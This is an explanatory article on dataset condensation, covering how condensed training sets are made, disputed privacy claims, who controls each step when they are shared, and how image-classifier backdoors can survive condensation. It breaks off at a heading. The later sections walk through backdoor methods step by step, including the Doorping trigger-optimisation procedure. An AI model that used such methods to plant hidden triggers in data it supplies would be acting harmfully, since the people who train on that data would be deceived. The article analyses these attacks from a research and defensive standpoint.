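# Trust in condensed datasets received in place of the original data

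## How a condensed dataset is made and what it leaves out

Dataset condensation is a machine-learning technique that replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one. A model trained on the small set should perform about as well as one trained on the large set. Many papers call this technique "dataset distillation".

Suppose a company wants software that sorts photographs into ten classes, and another firm holds 50,000 suitable labelled photographs. The firm keeps the photographs and sends the company 100 synthetic images, ten per class. *SNEAKDOOR* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes this sort of arrangement, in which one party shares a compact version of its data for privacy or bandwidth reasons and the other trusts it as a stand-in. The company can look through all 100 images in a minute or two and test the model it trains on them, but it cannot compare them with the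 original photographs because it never had those.

The 50,000 photographs are the original dataset, written $T$ below, and the 100 images are the condensed dataset, $S$. The firm is the provider, the company is the recipient, and the model that the company trains is the downstream model. The usual statement of the goal is that the two training sets should lead to about the same average error on new data:

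$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{\theta_T}(x),y)\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{\theta_S}(x),y)\big]$$

Here $f_{\theta_T}$ and $f_{\theta_S}$ are the models trained on $T$ and on $S$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. The condition concerns how the two models perform and does not require any sample in $S$ to resemble any record in $T$.

Condensation differs from coreset selection, which picks a small subset of the real records. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (Mittal, Mehra and Kimball, 2026) gives the two problems the same objective, but selection adds the constraint that every chosen item must belong to the original dataset. Knowledge distillation, despite the similar name, shrinks a model by training a small network to imitate a large one. Generative models such as image generators are built to produce samples that look real, whereas condensed samples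 are meant to train a model well. These distinctions have become less clear in practice, since several recent condensation methods draw their images from a pretrained image generator, and RDED, one of the more successful methods, builds them from patches of real photographs.

### Making the synthetic samples

*Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea as a two-level optimisation. Its simplest form is as follows.

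1. Fill the synthetic images with random pixels and give each one a fixed class label.
2. Take a network with random starting weights $\theta_0$ and train it on the synthetic images for one step, $\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \tilde\eta\,\nabla\ell(S,\theta_0)$, where $\tilde\eta$ is the step size.
3. Measure the loss of the updated network on a batch of real images from the original.
4. Work out how that loss would change if each synthetic pixel changed slightly, and shift the pixels (and the step size) so as to lower it.

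The procedure then repeats from step 2 many times, each time with new starting weights. Training the network is the inner level of the procedure, and adjusting the images is the outer level. Only steps 3 and 4 use the original data, and the provider runs both.

The early results, now out of date, came from strikingly small sets, though the accuracy was modest. Ten synthetic images of handwritten digits, one per digit, trained a network with known starting weights to 94% accuracy, against 99% for the full 60,000 images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, 100 synthetic images gave 54.0% with known starting weights and 36.8% with random ones, against about 80% for full training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, credit the 2018 work with higher figures: 64.6% from 100 images, against 84.8% from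 the whole of CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues did not report those figures in 2018, although Liu and colleagues did reach 64.9% in their own run of the method with a different network.

Step 4 is expensive, because the calculation has to run backwards through the whole of the inner training. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, found a way round this. A gradient is the list of changes that a batch of data would make to a network's weights at a given moment. If real and synthetic images produce nearly the same gradient at every stage of training, they should lead to nearly the same network. So the method minimises

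$$\min_S\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\Big[\sum_{t} D\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(S,\theta_t),\, \nabla_\theta \ell(T,\theta_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ depends on the angle between the two gradients, layer by layer. For each class the program draws a real batch and a synthetic batch, computes both gradients and adjusts the synthetic images to bring them closer. It then trains the network a little on the updated images and goes round again. With 100 images for CIFAR-10 this reached 44.9%, and with 500 images 53.9%, where the full set gave 84.8%. The same number of real photographs picked at random gave 26.0% and 43.4%.

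Gradient matching still trains a network inside the loop. Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, dropped the training altogether. Their method passes real and synthetic images through a network with random, untrained weights, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. It then adjusts the synthetic images until their average features agree with the average features of the real ones:

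$$\min_S\; \mathbb{E}_{\vartheta,\omega}\left\| \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{|T|} \psi_\vartheta\big(A(x_i,\omega)\big) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j=1}^{|S|} \psi_\vartheta\big(A(s_j,\omega)\big)\right\|^2$$

The $x_i$ are real images, the $s_j$ are synthetic images, $\psi_\vartheta$ is the random network, and $A(\cdot,\omega)$ applies the same random crop, rotation or similar change to both. The program compares them separately for each class and draws a new random network at every step. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, it ran about 45 times faster than the best gradient-matching method at the time.

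The formula compares only averages. *M3D* (2023), a later paper in the same line, criticizes earlier distribution-matching methods for aligning only the mean of the features and ignoring how they spread around it. (Yang and colleagues describe the 2021 method as matching covariances, but the formula they print compares means.) Gradient matching is more closely related to distribution matching than it looks. Zhao and Bilen show that for images of one class, the gradient at each output of the network's last layer is a weighted average of features, with more weight on images that the network gets wrong.

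### Large image sets and soft labels

Methods that train networks inside the optimisation loop do not scale well to ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The first approach that worked there has three stages, which *Soft Label Pruning and Quantization for Large-Scale Dataset Distillation* (Xiao and He, 2026) calls squeeze, recover and relabel. In the first stage, the provider trains an ordinary classifier on the original data. In the second, the provider optimises synthetic images so that the classifier assigns them to the intended class, and so that the averages and variances inside its layers match those stored from training on the original data. In the third, the classifier labels the synthetic images afresh.

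The new labels are soft. A hard label names one class, while a soft label gives a probability for every class, so a picture of a wolf might carry 0.7 for wolf, 0.2 for husky and small amounts for everything else. The teacher produces a separate soft label for each crop and flip of each image that the recipient will use in training. These add up: on ImageNet-1K, Xiao and He put the labels at 30 to 40 times the storage of the images. (Their own method cuts this by a factor of 78.)

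How much of the accuracy comes from the images, then, and how much from the labels? Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, trained the same type of network, a ResNet-18, on several small versions of ImageNet-1K under three kinds of labelling. With 50 images per class, the test accuracies (in per cent) included these:

| Training images | Hard labels | One fixed soft label per image | New soft label for each altered view |
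|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L (squeeze, recover, relabel) | 9.8 | 27.6 | 52.6 |
| RDED (patches of real photographs) | 38.5 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
| Real photographs chosen at random | 28.5 | 48.5 | 58.1 |

Training on the full original dataset gave 62.5% for the same amount of computation. The SRe2L images are nearly useless for training with hard labels, but they give respectable results when a teacher model guides training throughout. With that guidance, randomly chosen photographs do at least as well as the images from either method.

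Newer methods get better results from the images themselves. *Dataset Distillation via Drifting* (Cazenavette, Quan and colleagues, 2026) pulls the features of each synthetic image towards those of real images and away from those of other synthetic images. Its best set with 50 images per class reached 41.1% with hard labels, 54.3% with fixed soft labels and 58.1% with a teacher relabelling every view. A comparable set with ten images per class reached 26.0%, 40.5% and 49.5%. These numbers are not exactly comparable with those in the table because the training recipes differ. For example, RDED with ten images per class and hard labels scores 22.1% in one paper and 14.3% in the other.

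Mittal and colleagues compared seven recent condensation methods with four ways of selecting real images. They found that on large datasets, the best condensed sets performed as well as the selected ones or worse. The selected sets also covered more of the original's range. So a condensed dataset seems to leave out some of the variety in its source, even when models trained on it remain accurate. A recipient who cannot have real records may still have no better option.

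The labels matter as much to the recipient as the images. For large image sets, the package may contain far more label data than image data, or it may include the teacher network itself, and the provider supplies all of it. The recipient cannot tell from a good test score alone which part of the package produced it.

### Why the step cannot be reversed

Averaging loses information about how values are spread. In a toy example with one class and one feature, brightness on a scale from 0 to 10, original A has four photographs with brightness 4, 5, 5 and 6. Original B has four with brightness 1, 1, 9 and 9, half of them night scenes and half snow. The condensed dataset has two images, with brightness 4 and 6, so its average is 5, the same as that of both originals.

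$$\frac{4+5+5+6}{4} \;=\; \frac{1+1+9+9}{4} \;=\; \frac{4+6}{2} \;=\; 5$$

The matching loss is exactly zero for both originals, so someone who holds only the two synthetic images cannot tell whether they came from A or B, and cannot use them to check a provider's claim that they came from A.

Real distribution matching is harder to satisfy because it averages over many random networks. Most of them would give night scenes and snow a different average from middling photographs, which would rule out a coincidence this crude. But in practice the optimisation makes the loss small, never zero, and many different original datasets can give a small loss with the same condensed set.

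Any fixed condensation procedure must turn many different originals into the same condensed set, because at ordinary pixel precision there are vastly more possible originals than possible condensed sets. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the original dataset holds about 154 million numbers and a condensed set of 100 images holds about 307,000. Most of the possible originals would be meaningless noise, and this counting argument does not show that two *plausible* originals would produce the same condensed set, though the toy example suggests how they could. The argument also does not show that the condensed set keeps the original private, since the condensed set may still reveal something about particular records.

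An odd-looking image is weak evidence of tampering, because condensed images that nobody has tampered with often look odd too. Wang and colleagues found that images optimised for one known set of starting weights tend to resemble random noise, while images optimised for random starting weights show recognisable features of their class. Zhao and colleagues say they want informative samples, not "real-looking" ones, and Zhao and Bilen add that forcing images to look real may make them worse training data. Some recent methods, including drifting, produce natural-looking images, so appearance varies with the method.

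### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

Whoever makes a condensed dataset can optimise it for any loss they choose. In 2018, Wang and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with one that rewards mistakes on a single category, and the resulting images damaged a well-trained classifier in one training step.

Most later work studies a subtler harm, the backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. The trigger is a pattern or small change to the input. In the simplest attack that Liu and colleagues tried, it was a two-by-two-pixel white square in the bottom right corner of the image. The target class is the label that the backdoored model gives to inputs containing the trigger.

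Two measurements describe the result. Clean test accuracy is the downstream model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Suppose the target class is "airplane" and there are 10,000 test photographs, 1,000 of each class. If the model labels 6,400 of them correctly, its clean test accuracy is 0.64. If the researcher then adds the white square to all 10,000 and the model labels 9,500 of them airplanes, the attack success rate is 0.95. An untampered model would also have an attack success rate above zero, because a tenth of the photographs show airplanes; Liu and colleagues measured rates between 0.042 and 0.120 on such models. A recipient with some test photographs can measure clean test accuracy but would need to know the trigger to measure attack success rate.

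The poisoning ratio is the share of samples that the attacker alters before condensation, but researchers calculate it differently. Liu and colleagues divide by the size of the whole original dataset, so a ratio of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 means 500 altered photographs out of 50,000. Yang and colleagues divide by the size of the target class, which has 5,000 photographs, so the same ratio means 50 altered photographs.

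## Why parties share condensed datasets and who controls each step

Who could insert a backdoor into a condensed dataset depends on why the parties are exchanging it. A hospital that cannot release its scans keeps the originals and runs the condensation itself. The recipient then has almost nothing to compare the condensed dataset with. A company that hires a contractor to condense its photographs also keeps the originals, but the contractor controls the condensation. The company can check the result against the originals, though it may lack the computing power to do so.

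### Who does what in each arrangement

Attack papers often start from a data owner who, like the firm with the 50,000 photographs, will not hand over the records. *InkDrop* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proprietary interest in the data as a reason besides privacy. The owner holds the original data, condenses it and sends the file. The recipient sees the synthetic images, their labels and whatever the owner chooses to say about them.

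The sender may also distrust the receiver. *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) considers a shop or a city facility that records its clients and sends a condensed dataset to a cloud server for training. The concern there is that the server's operator might try to learn about the people in the original data, whereas the backdoor papers are concerned with attacks by the sender. Both concerns can be justified in the same exchange, and a measure that addresses one may do nothing about the other.

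Sometimes the sender has no secret to keep and only lacks bandwidth. The roles are the same as before: the sender holds the original, condenses it and transmits the result. For CIFAR-10 the saving is easy to work out, since ordinary images use one byte for each of their 3,072 values:

$$50{,}000 \times 3{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 153.6 \text{ MB} \qquad\qquad 100 \times 3{,}072 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.3 \text{ MB}$$

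Sending 100 condensed images in place of the original dataset saves about 153.3 MB, a reduction by a factor of 500. On a connection of 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes a quarter of a second instead of two minutes.

The real saving is often smaller. As Dong and colleagues point out, the pixels of a condensed image need not stay within the range of real ones, so a sender may want to store each value as a four-byte number, which brings the 100 images to 1.2 MB. More accurate condensed datasets also tend to be larger. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a condensed CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images per class that trained a model to 85.5% accuracy, slightly above the 84.8% it gives for the full set. Those 10,000 images take up 30.7 MB at one byte per value and 122.9 MB at four, which is most of the original's size. For ImageNet-1K, the soft labels can take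 up many times more space than the images. Saving bandwidth is therefore a good reason to share very small sets over slow links, but it matters less for the sets that work best. It also doesn't justify withholding all the original data, since a sender with nothing to hide could include a few hundred real records.

A buyer may choose the condensed dataset because it costs less. In one of the two scenarios that Liu and colleagues consider, the victim could have bought an original with millions of images but instead buys a small synthetic set from the attacker. The seller holds the original, runs the condensation and delivers the file, perhaps through a marketplace. The buyer sees the condensed set and the seller's description of it. The original may well be for sale too, in which case the buyer has decided not to pay for the chance to compare the two.

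In the other scenario from Liu and colleagues, the victim already has the data. It might keep a large dataset in Amazon's cloud storage and pay a service to condense it. The service receives a copy, condenses it and returns the result, so this customer, unlike other recipients, can always compare the condensed set with the original. It can train a model on each and compare the models, or repeat part of the condensation. But customers hire such a service because they cannot store or process so much data themselves, so they may be unable to run a check that needs the same computing power. Privacy cannot be the motive either, because the customer has sent its records to someone else.

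Federated learning lets several parties, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their records. In the simplest use of condensation, each client condenses its own data and sends the result to a central server. The server sees many condensed datasets and none of the originals, and each client has full control over its own contribution. In *Secure Federated Dataset Distillation* (Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and colleagues, 2025), clients instead compute updates from their private data, and the server uses these to refine a single synthetic dataset. No client controls the whole condensation, although a malicious one can still send poisoned updates. The server could try to reconstruct private records from the updates, so the clients obscure them with a form of noise. Arazzi and colleagues report that the scheme withstands backdoor attacks if enough clients take part, a condition that may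 be hard to meet for a small group, such as three hospitals.

Finally, someone can publish a condensed dataset for anyone to download. Chen and colleagues imagine a data owner doing this on Kaggle or Hugging Face, two websites that host datasets. The owner holds the original and condenses it, and the website stores and delivers the condensed file. The person who downloads it sees the file and its description page, and may know very little about who made it. If the original is public, as CIFAR-10 is, that person can at least download it and compare the two.

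An attacker could occupy five positions in these arrangements:

| Attacker's position | Access to the original | What the attacker can change | What the recipient sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor to the original | Their own records only | Those records and their labels, before condensation | A condensed dataset from a provider who may be honest and unaware of the problem |
| Provider | Full | The records, the condensation, the labels and the description | The finished dataset and the provider's description |
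| Contracted service | Full, from the customer's copy | The condensation and the dataset it returns | The finished dataset and the true original |
| Interceptor | None needed | The file on its way to the recipient | A file that appears to come from the provider |
| Host | None needed | The stored file and the page that describes it | Whatever file and description the host delivers |

A federated client is a provider if it sends a condensed dataset, and closer to a contributor if it sends updates. The provider has the most freedom of the five, and the main attack papers assume the attacker has this kind of control. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the original data and sole control over the condensation. Liu and colleagues' attack requires only control over the condensation, so a contracted service could also carry it out on clean records supplied by its customer. In neither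 paper can the attacker interfere with the recipient's training. An interceptor or a host has less freedom than the provider but doesn't need the provider's cooperation.

### Does condensation protect the original records?

Privacy is the strongest justification for withholding the original, so it matters a good deal whether condensation protects anyone's privacy.

Dong and colleagues claimed that it does, and that the protection comes free with the gain in efficiency. They tested it against membership inference, an attack that tries to establish whether a particular record was in the original. Membership can be sensitive in itself: if a face was in a shop's training data, its owner visited the shop. The simplest version of the attack relies on the fact that a model usually has a lower loss on records it trained on. The attacker chooses a threshold and calls every record below it a member.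 When half of the candidates are members, pure guessing is right 50% of the time, so researchers report how far the attacker beats that:

$$\text{attack advantage} = 2 \times (\text{accuracy} - 50\%)$$

An advantage of 0% means the attack is no better than guessing, and 100% means it is always right.

Their theoretical argument is about distribution matching with a simplified, linear network. In that case condensation shifts all the starting images by the same amount, so that their average comes to equal the average of the original:

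$$s_i = s'_i - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j=1}^{|S|} s'_j + \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j=1}^{|T|} x_j$$

Here $s'_i$ is a starting image and $s_i$ is the condensed image it becomes. If the starting images are random noise, each real record affects the result only through the average, where its weight is $1/|T|$. They derived from this, and from an assumption about how training determines a model's parameters, that removing one record changes the downstream model by an amount of order $|S|/|T|$, which is small when the condensed dataset is small.

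The starting images can determine whether a condensed dataset contains real records. In the toy example, the original images have brightness 4, 5, 5 and 6, which average 5. If the provider starts from noise with values −1 and 1, the formula adds 5 to each and gives 4 and 6. If the provider starts from two of the real photographs, with brightness 4 and 6, their average is already 5, so the formula leaves them unchanged and the "synthetic" dataset consists of two real records. A recipient who gets the values 4 and 6 cannot tell which starting images the provider used.

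The experiments showed the same dependence. Dong and colleagues used distribution matching to condense CIFAR-10 to 1% of its size, then attacked the downstream model. The attack advantage was 1.06% (± 1.20 points) when they started from noise, but 64.2% when they started from real photographs and tried to identify those photographs. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, the same attack on real starting pictures had an advantage of 83.7%, much worse than the 21.0% from training directly on a random 1% of the real pictures.

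They also compared condensation with generators that offer differential privacy, the standard formal guarantee in this field. A procedure $M$ is differentially private if adding or removing any single record barely changes how likely each possible outcome is. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes $O$,

$$P[M(D) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

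where $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the stronger the guarantee: $\varepsilon = 2$ lets the probability change by a factor of about 7, and $\varepsilon = 8$ by a factor of about 3,000. On Fashion-MNIST, a set condensed to 2% of the original trained a model to 86.1% accuracy. The best of the private generators, with $\varepsilon = 10$, managed 70.9% from a full-sized set. But the condensed set had no such guarantee. Dong and colleagues gave it an "empirical" $\varepsilon$ of 2.30, which they calculated from how well one attack had worked.

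The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Three months after it appeared, *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* (Carlini, Feldman and Nasr, 2022) rebutted it. The most damaging point was about the comparison with real data. Dong and colleagues had reported an attack advantage of 92.8% for training on a random 1% of CIFAR-10, against 1.06% for the condensed dataset. But they had measured the two differently. For the condensed dataset, the attacker had to pick out members from the whole collection, while for the random 1% the attacker only had to separate the chosen photographs from an equal number of others, which is far easier. Carlini and colleagues repeated the second measurement on the whole collection and got 1.6%. That is low because nearly all of the members play no part in training the model, so an attacker can't use the model to identify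 them. Given the margin of error, condensation protected members no better than discarding a random 99% of the photographs.

They also disputed that condensation gave privacy without a loss of accuracy. A network trained on the condensed CIFAR-10 reached 59% accuracy. The same type of network reached 61%, with a formal guarantee of $\varepsilon = 8$, when trained with DP-SGD, an established method that limits the influence of each record during training and adds noise. The attack advantage against DP-SGD was 2.8%, within the margin of error of the figure for condensation. Other published models with differential privacy reached 64% and 66% at $\varepsilon = 2$. The comparison is slightly unfair to condensation as a way of sharing data, because DP-SGD produces a trained model and some recipients want data they can reuse. It does answer the claim about models, which is the one Dong and colleagues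 tested.

Carlini and colleagues also criticized the theory. In the linear case, condensation subtracts one average and adds another, which does not produce better training images than the ones the provider started with, so they considered this case uninformative about condensation that works. They noted too that the assumption about how training chooses a model's weights already implies differential privacy, so a proof that relies on it is largely circular.

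Their last experiment was about rare records. They removed almost all of one class from CIFAR-10, leaving one example in one version and two in the other, and then condensed both versions from random starting images. By querying the downstream models, they could tell every time which version a model came from. The dataset is contrived, but the test is fair because a privacy guarantee is supposed to hold for every record in every dataset. A patient with an unusual disease may be exposed in much the same way as that second example.

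Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, examined such worst cases more systematically. They gave 500 CIFAR-10 photographs wrong labels, because a model has to fit each mislabelled photograph individually and so tends to reveal that it was in the training data. For each method they trained 32 models, and each of these photographs was in the training data of 16 of them. They then measured what share of members (photographs in a model's training data) an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members. Guessing would identify about 0.1% of members. The condensed datasets had 1,000 images per class. Besides the matching methods already described, they tested trajectory matching, which adjusts the synthetic images until a network training on them passes through similar weights to one training on the original data. Their "outside"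 starting images came from a related public collection.

| Method | Starting images | Clean test accuracy (%) | Members identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Real records | 84.33 | 18.02 |
| Distribution matching | Outside images | 75.00 | 0.18 |
| Distribution matching | Noise | 72.52 | 0.24 |
| Gradient matching | Real records | 84.43 | 17.74 |
| Trajectory matching (MTT) | Real records | 81.81 | 1.51 |
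| Trajectory matching (MTT) | Outside images | 80.42 | 0.18 |
| DP-SGD, no condensation | – | 83.26 | 0.40 |
| DP-SGD, higher accuracy | – | 90.36 | 9.31 |
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78 | 100.00 |

The 18% rate for distribution matching averages two very different groups. About one record in five served as a starting image, and the attacker identified 88.9% of the mislabelled photographs in that group. For the rest, the rate was 0.16%, close to guessing. So most people in the original data would be fairly safe from this attack, but those whose records served as starting images would have almost no protection. Starting from real records is common in practice, according to Zhao and Zhang, and it usually gives better accuracy.

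The low rate for trajectory matching is misleading in a different way. Zhao and Zhang found that the synthetic images that had started from real records were nearly identical to the private photographs. Their attack did not detect this because it used only the downstream model, but the recipient of a condensed dataset could look at the images directly.

Images that look nothing like the original data may also leak private information. In the same study, Zhao and Zhang tested a related technique in which a "teacher" model trained on private data labels synthetic images to train a second model. The attacker identified 43.38% of the mislabelled members, although the second model never trained on a private record. Condensation for large image sets also uses a teacher's labels, so it could plausibly leak in the same way, but Zhao and Zhang did not test this.

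Starting from outside images looks like the best option without a formal guarantee. With that start, trajectory matching gave 80.42% accuracy and an identification rate close to guessing, but it took almost 40 times as long as ordinary training. DP-SGD was about three points more accurate and took less than half the time of ordinary training. A low identification rate in one test also does not rule out a better attack, particularly one that uses the condensed dataset directly.

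Chen and colleagues attempted such an attack in 2026. They trained a network on the published set, recorded how its loss fell, and inferred from the curve which condensation method and type of network the owner had used. In most of their tests, they identified the correct combination out of 20 more than 75% of the time. They then trained a copy of the owner's model and used the outputs of all its layers to infer membership. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attack identified 74.8% of members with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

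The set-up they describe makes this seemingly alarming number hard to interpret. They condensed 80% of the training photographs and took the "members" for the attack from the other 20%. If that description is accurate, the supposed members had no influence on the condensed dataset, and a high score cannot show that the dataset revealed them. The non-members also seem to come from a different collection, so the attack may partly have learned to tell the two collections apart. Their attempt to reconstruct private images has a similar weakness. They count a generated picture as a recovered record if a classifier assigns it to the right class, so a convincing new picture of a frog would count. The inference about methods and networks is better supported. It shows that a published set can expose details of how its owner made it, which is less harmful than exposing the people in it.

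The remaining option is to build differential privacy into the condensation. *SoK* (2025), a review of ways to minimise the data that machine learning exposes, concludes that condensation has no formal guarantee against inference from the synthetic examples unless the provider adds explicit privacy constraints. *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation* (2025) aims to reduce how much the added noise degrades the results, and *DP-GENG* (2025) guides the condensation with data from a differentially private generator. *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* (2026) condenses patient records and adds calibrated random noise at every update of the synthetic data, which gives a formal $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee for the original data. The synthetic records also lay further from the nearest real record than real records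 lay from one another. This suggests that the method does not simply copy records, but synthetic data can leak information about the original without resembling it, so the guarantee has to come from the noise.

A recipient who accepts ordinary condensation for privacy often gives up comparing the file with the original in return for partial protection at best. If the provider started from real records, some of them may be nearly visible in the file. If the provider started from noise or outside images, most records are probably hard to identify, but this isn't guaranteed, and accuracy suffers. Differentially private condensation does protect the records if the provider added the noise as claimed and $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the guarantee to be meaningful.

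Even then, the privacy protection covers the people in the original data, not the recipient. A provider can satisfy every privacy requirement and still plant a backdoor, because differential privacy limits what the output reveals about individual records but does not restrict what the provider teaches the model. The recipient also has no easy way to confirm which starting images the provider used or how much noise it added. An owner who invokes privacy is therefore asking the recipient to trust both how it treated the records and what it put in the file.

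### Evidence of real use and real incidents

Research on sharing condensed datasets was active in 2025 and 2026, especially for medical data. Examples include the work on private clinical condensation, *High-Order Progressive Trajectory Matching for Medical Image Dataset Distillation* (2025) and *Geometric Characterisation and Structured Trajectory Surrogates for Clinical Dataset Condensation* (2026). These papers show that researchers think hospitals could use condensed datasets, but they aren't evidence that hospitals exchange them.

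The attack papers are also a poor guide to practice, because their scenarios are hypothetical. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they expected condensation to become a commercial service. Chen and colleagues name Kaggle and Hugging Face as places where an owner might publish a condensed dataset, and they link to an example on each. Judging by their titles, the Kaggle example contains data about a chemical distillation column and the Hugging Face example is training data for knowledge distillation, so neither looks like a condensed dataset in the sense used here. None of this is good evidence that sharing condensed datasets is either common or rare.

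None of these attack scenarios comes from a documented case in which someone poisoned a condensed dataset and a recipient trained on it, and the experiments behind them use public research collections. This is weak evidence that no such case has occurred, because laboratory studies are not designed to record incidents, and a recipient whose model did well on ordinary test images would have had no reason to report one.

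## How a provider can make a backdoor survive condensation

An attacker typically plants a backdoor in an ordinary training set by adding a trigger to about 1% of the samples and changing their labels to the target class. For CIFAR-10 that means 500 photographs, so a network has many examples from which to learn to associate the trigger with the target class. In a condensed dataset of 100 images, 1% is a single image. When Liu and colleagues altered one image of a condensed CIFAR-10 in this way, the attack success rate was only 0.152, little better than on an untampered model. Clean test accuracy was 0.405, compared with about 0.48 for the same method and type of network in their main experiments, so the altered image may also have reduced accuracy.

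Altering ten or twenty images would presumably work better, but the recipient might well notice them in so small a set, and each altered image leaves the model with less to learn from. It is easier for a provider to add the trigger before or during condensation.

### A fixed trigger in the original dataset

Liu and colleagues call the simplest version the naive attack. The attacker puts a white two-by-two-pixel square in the corner of 1% of the original photographs, relabels them as airplanes and runs an ordinary condensation method on the result. The attacker never edits the synthetic images directly. A method that captures whatever is informative about the class "airplane" may capture the white square too.

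The naive attack's backdoor sometimes survives condensation. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 0.692 with the 2018 condensation method and AlexNet, an early image classifier. With ConvNet, a small five-layer network, the rate was 0.105, about what a model with no backdoor would give. The main experiments covered 16 combinations of dataset, condensation method and network, and the naive attack scored between 0.093 and 0.136 in 11 of them. Four of the five exceptions used SVHN, a collection of digits from house-number plates, with rates from 0.333 to 0.797.

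Why does the trigger so often disappear? Liu and colleagues suspect that it gets lost when the method compresses the data, or that the optimisation treats it as noise. They did not test this directly, but some arithmetic shows how weak the signal is. If the attacker picks the 500 photographs at random, about 50 are airplanes already, so the airplane class grows from 5,000 photographs to 5,450. Suppose the corner pixels have an average brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the white square has brightness 1. The new average for those pixels is

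$$\frac{4{,}950 \times 0.5 + 500 \times 1}{5{,}450} \approx 0.546$$

A method that matched raw averages would therefore brighten four of the image's 1,024 pixels by less than a twentieth of the full range. Real methods compare losses, gradients or features instead of raw pixels, but they dilute the trigger to a similar degree. In the 2018 method, each batch of 1,024 original photographs would contain about ten with the trigger, and the other 1,014 would dominate the update to the synthetic images.

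If dilution weakens the attack, a stronger signal should restore it, and in several settings it did. On Fashion-MNIST, with the 2018 method and AlexNet, widening the square from two pixels to three raised the success rate from 0.103 to 0.729, and a four-pixel square raised it to 0.929. Clean test accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.809. Altering more photographs also helped. On STL10, another ten-class photograph collection, the naive attack's success rate stayed below 0.18 at poisoning ratios up to 0.05, but reached 0.990 when the attacker altered half of the original photographs. In some combinations, a stronger signal made little difference. With gradient matching and ConvNet on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 0.113 for the smallest square and 0.120 for the largest.

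This should reassure recipients who worry about tampering by outsiders. If someone slips a few hundred crudely altered photographs into a public collection and an honest provider later condenses it, the condensed dataset would carry little or none of the backdoor in most of the settings that Liu and colleagues tried.

Condensation is not a reliable defence against backdoors. The crude trigger survived in five of the 16 settings, and a contributor can easily enlarge a square. The recipient also can't tell whether the trigger would survive in their setting, since that depends on the original data and on how the provider condensed it. The abstract of *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* (Chung, Chou and colleagues, 2023) mentions unnamed recent studies in which condensation counteracted backdoors, but the paper presents triggers that condensation does not remove. *Dark Distillation*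 (2025) also disputes what it calls a common belief that condensed datasets resist backdoors, and presents an attack on finished condensed datasets that needs no access to the original data. Condensation gives much less protection against the party that runs it than against a contributor.

### Updating the trigger during condensation

The naive attack uses one trigger throughout, while the synthetic images and the network that guides them keep changing. Doorping, the stronger attack from Liu and colleagues, changes the trigger along with them. It relies on neurons, the units of a network that each output a number. Neurons in the second-to-last layer feed directly into the class scores, so a large change in the output of one can change the model's answer. The attack starts from random synthetic images and a random two-by-two-pixel trigger, then repeats the following steps.

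1. Train a network on the current synthetic images.
2. Feed the trigger into the network and select the neuron in the second-to-last layer with the largest total connection weight.
3. Adjust the trigger's pixels to make that neuron respond about ten times as strongly.
4. Add the adjusted trigger to 1% of the original photographs and give them the target label.
5. Update the synthetic images against this altered original, in whatever way the condensation method normally would.

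Step 3 is an ordinary optimisation. If the neuron's output for the current trigger is 0.8, the target is 8, and the program reduces the squared difference between the two:

$$(0.8 - 8)^2 = 51.84$$

It stops when this falls below 0.5, which happens once the output reaches about 7.3, or after 10,000 attempts.

A plain white square may have little effect on the network, so for the optimisation the altered photographs are just a few images labelled as airplanes that show something else. A trigger that strongly excites an influential neuron gives all of these images a shared feature. The condensation method can then reduce its error by producing synthetic images that train a network to associate that neuron with the target class. This is an interpretation, but another experiment is consistent with it. The attack became less effective when the trigger was designed to excite more neurons at once,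 including some with weaker connections. For CIFAR-10 with the 2018 method and AlexNet, the success rate was 0.999 with one neuron, 0.665 with five and 0.440 with ten.

The attacker has to control the condensation because steps 2 to 4 happen during it. Each adjustment requires the network's current weights, and the attacker has to add each new trigger to the original photographs before the next update. A contributor hands over records once and never sees those weights. A provider or a contracted service has both the weights and the records, and can carry out the attack without changing the condensation method's update rule.

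An earlier type of backdoor attack also optimises the trigger against a network, but only once. When Liu and colleagues tried this during condensation, the success rate fell sharply after several rounds, which suggests that Doorping works because it adjusts the trigger repeatedly.

The discarded triggers still work. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attackers saved the trigger from round 10 and tried it on a model trained on the synthetic images from round 400, and it worked every time. The provider therefore ends up with a collection of working triggers, and finding one does not reveal the others.

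### How well Doorping worked

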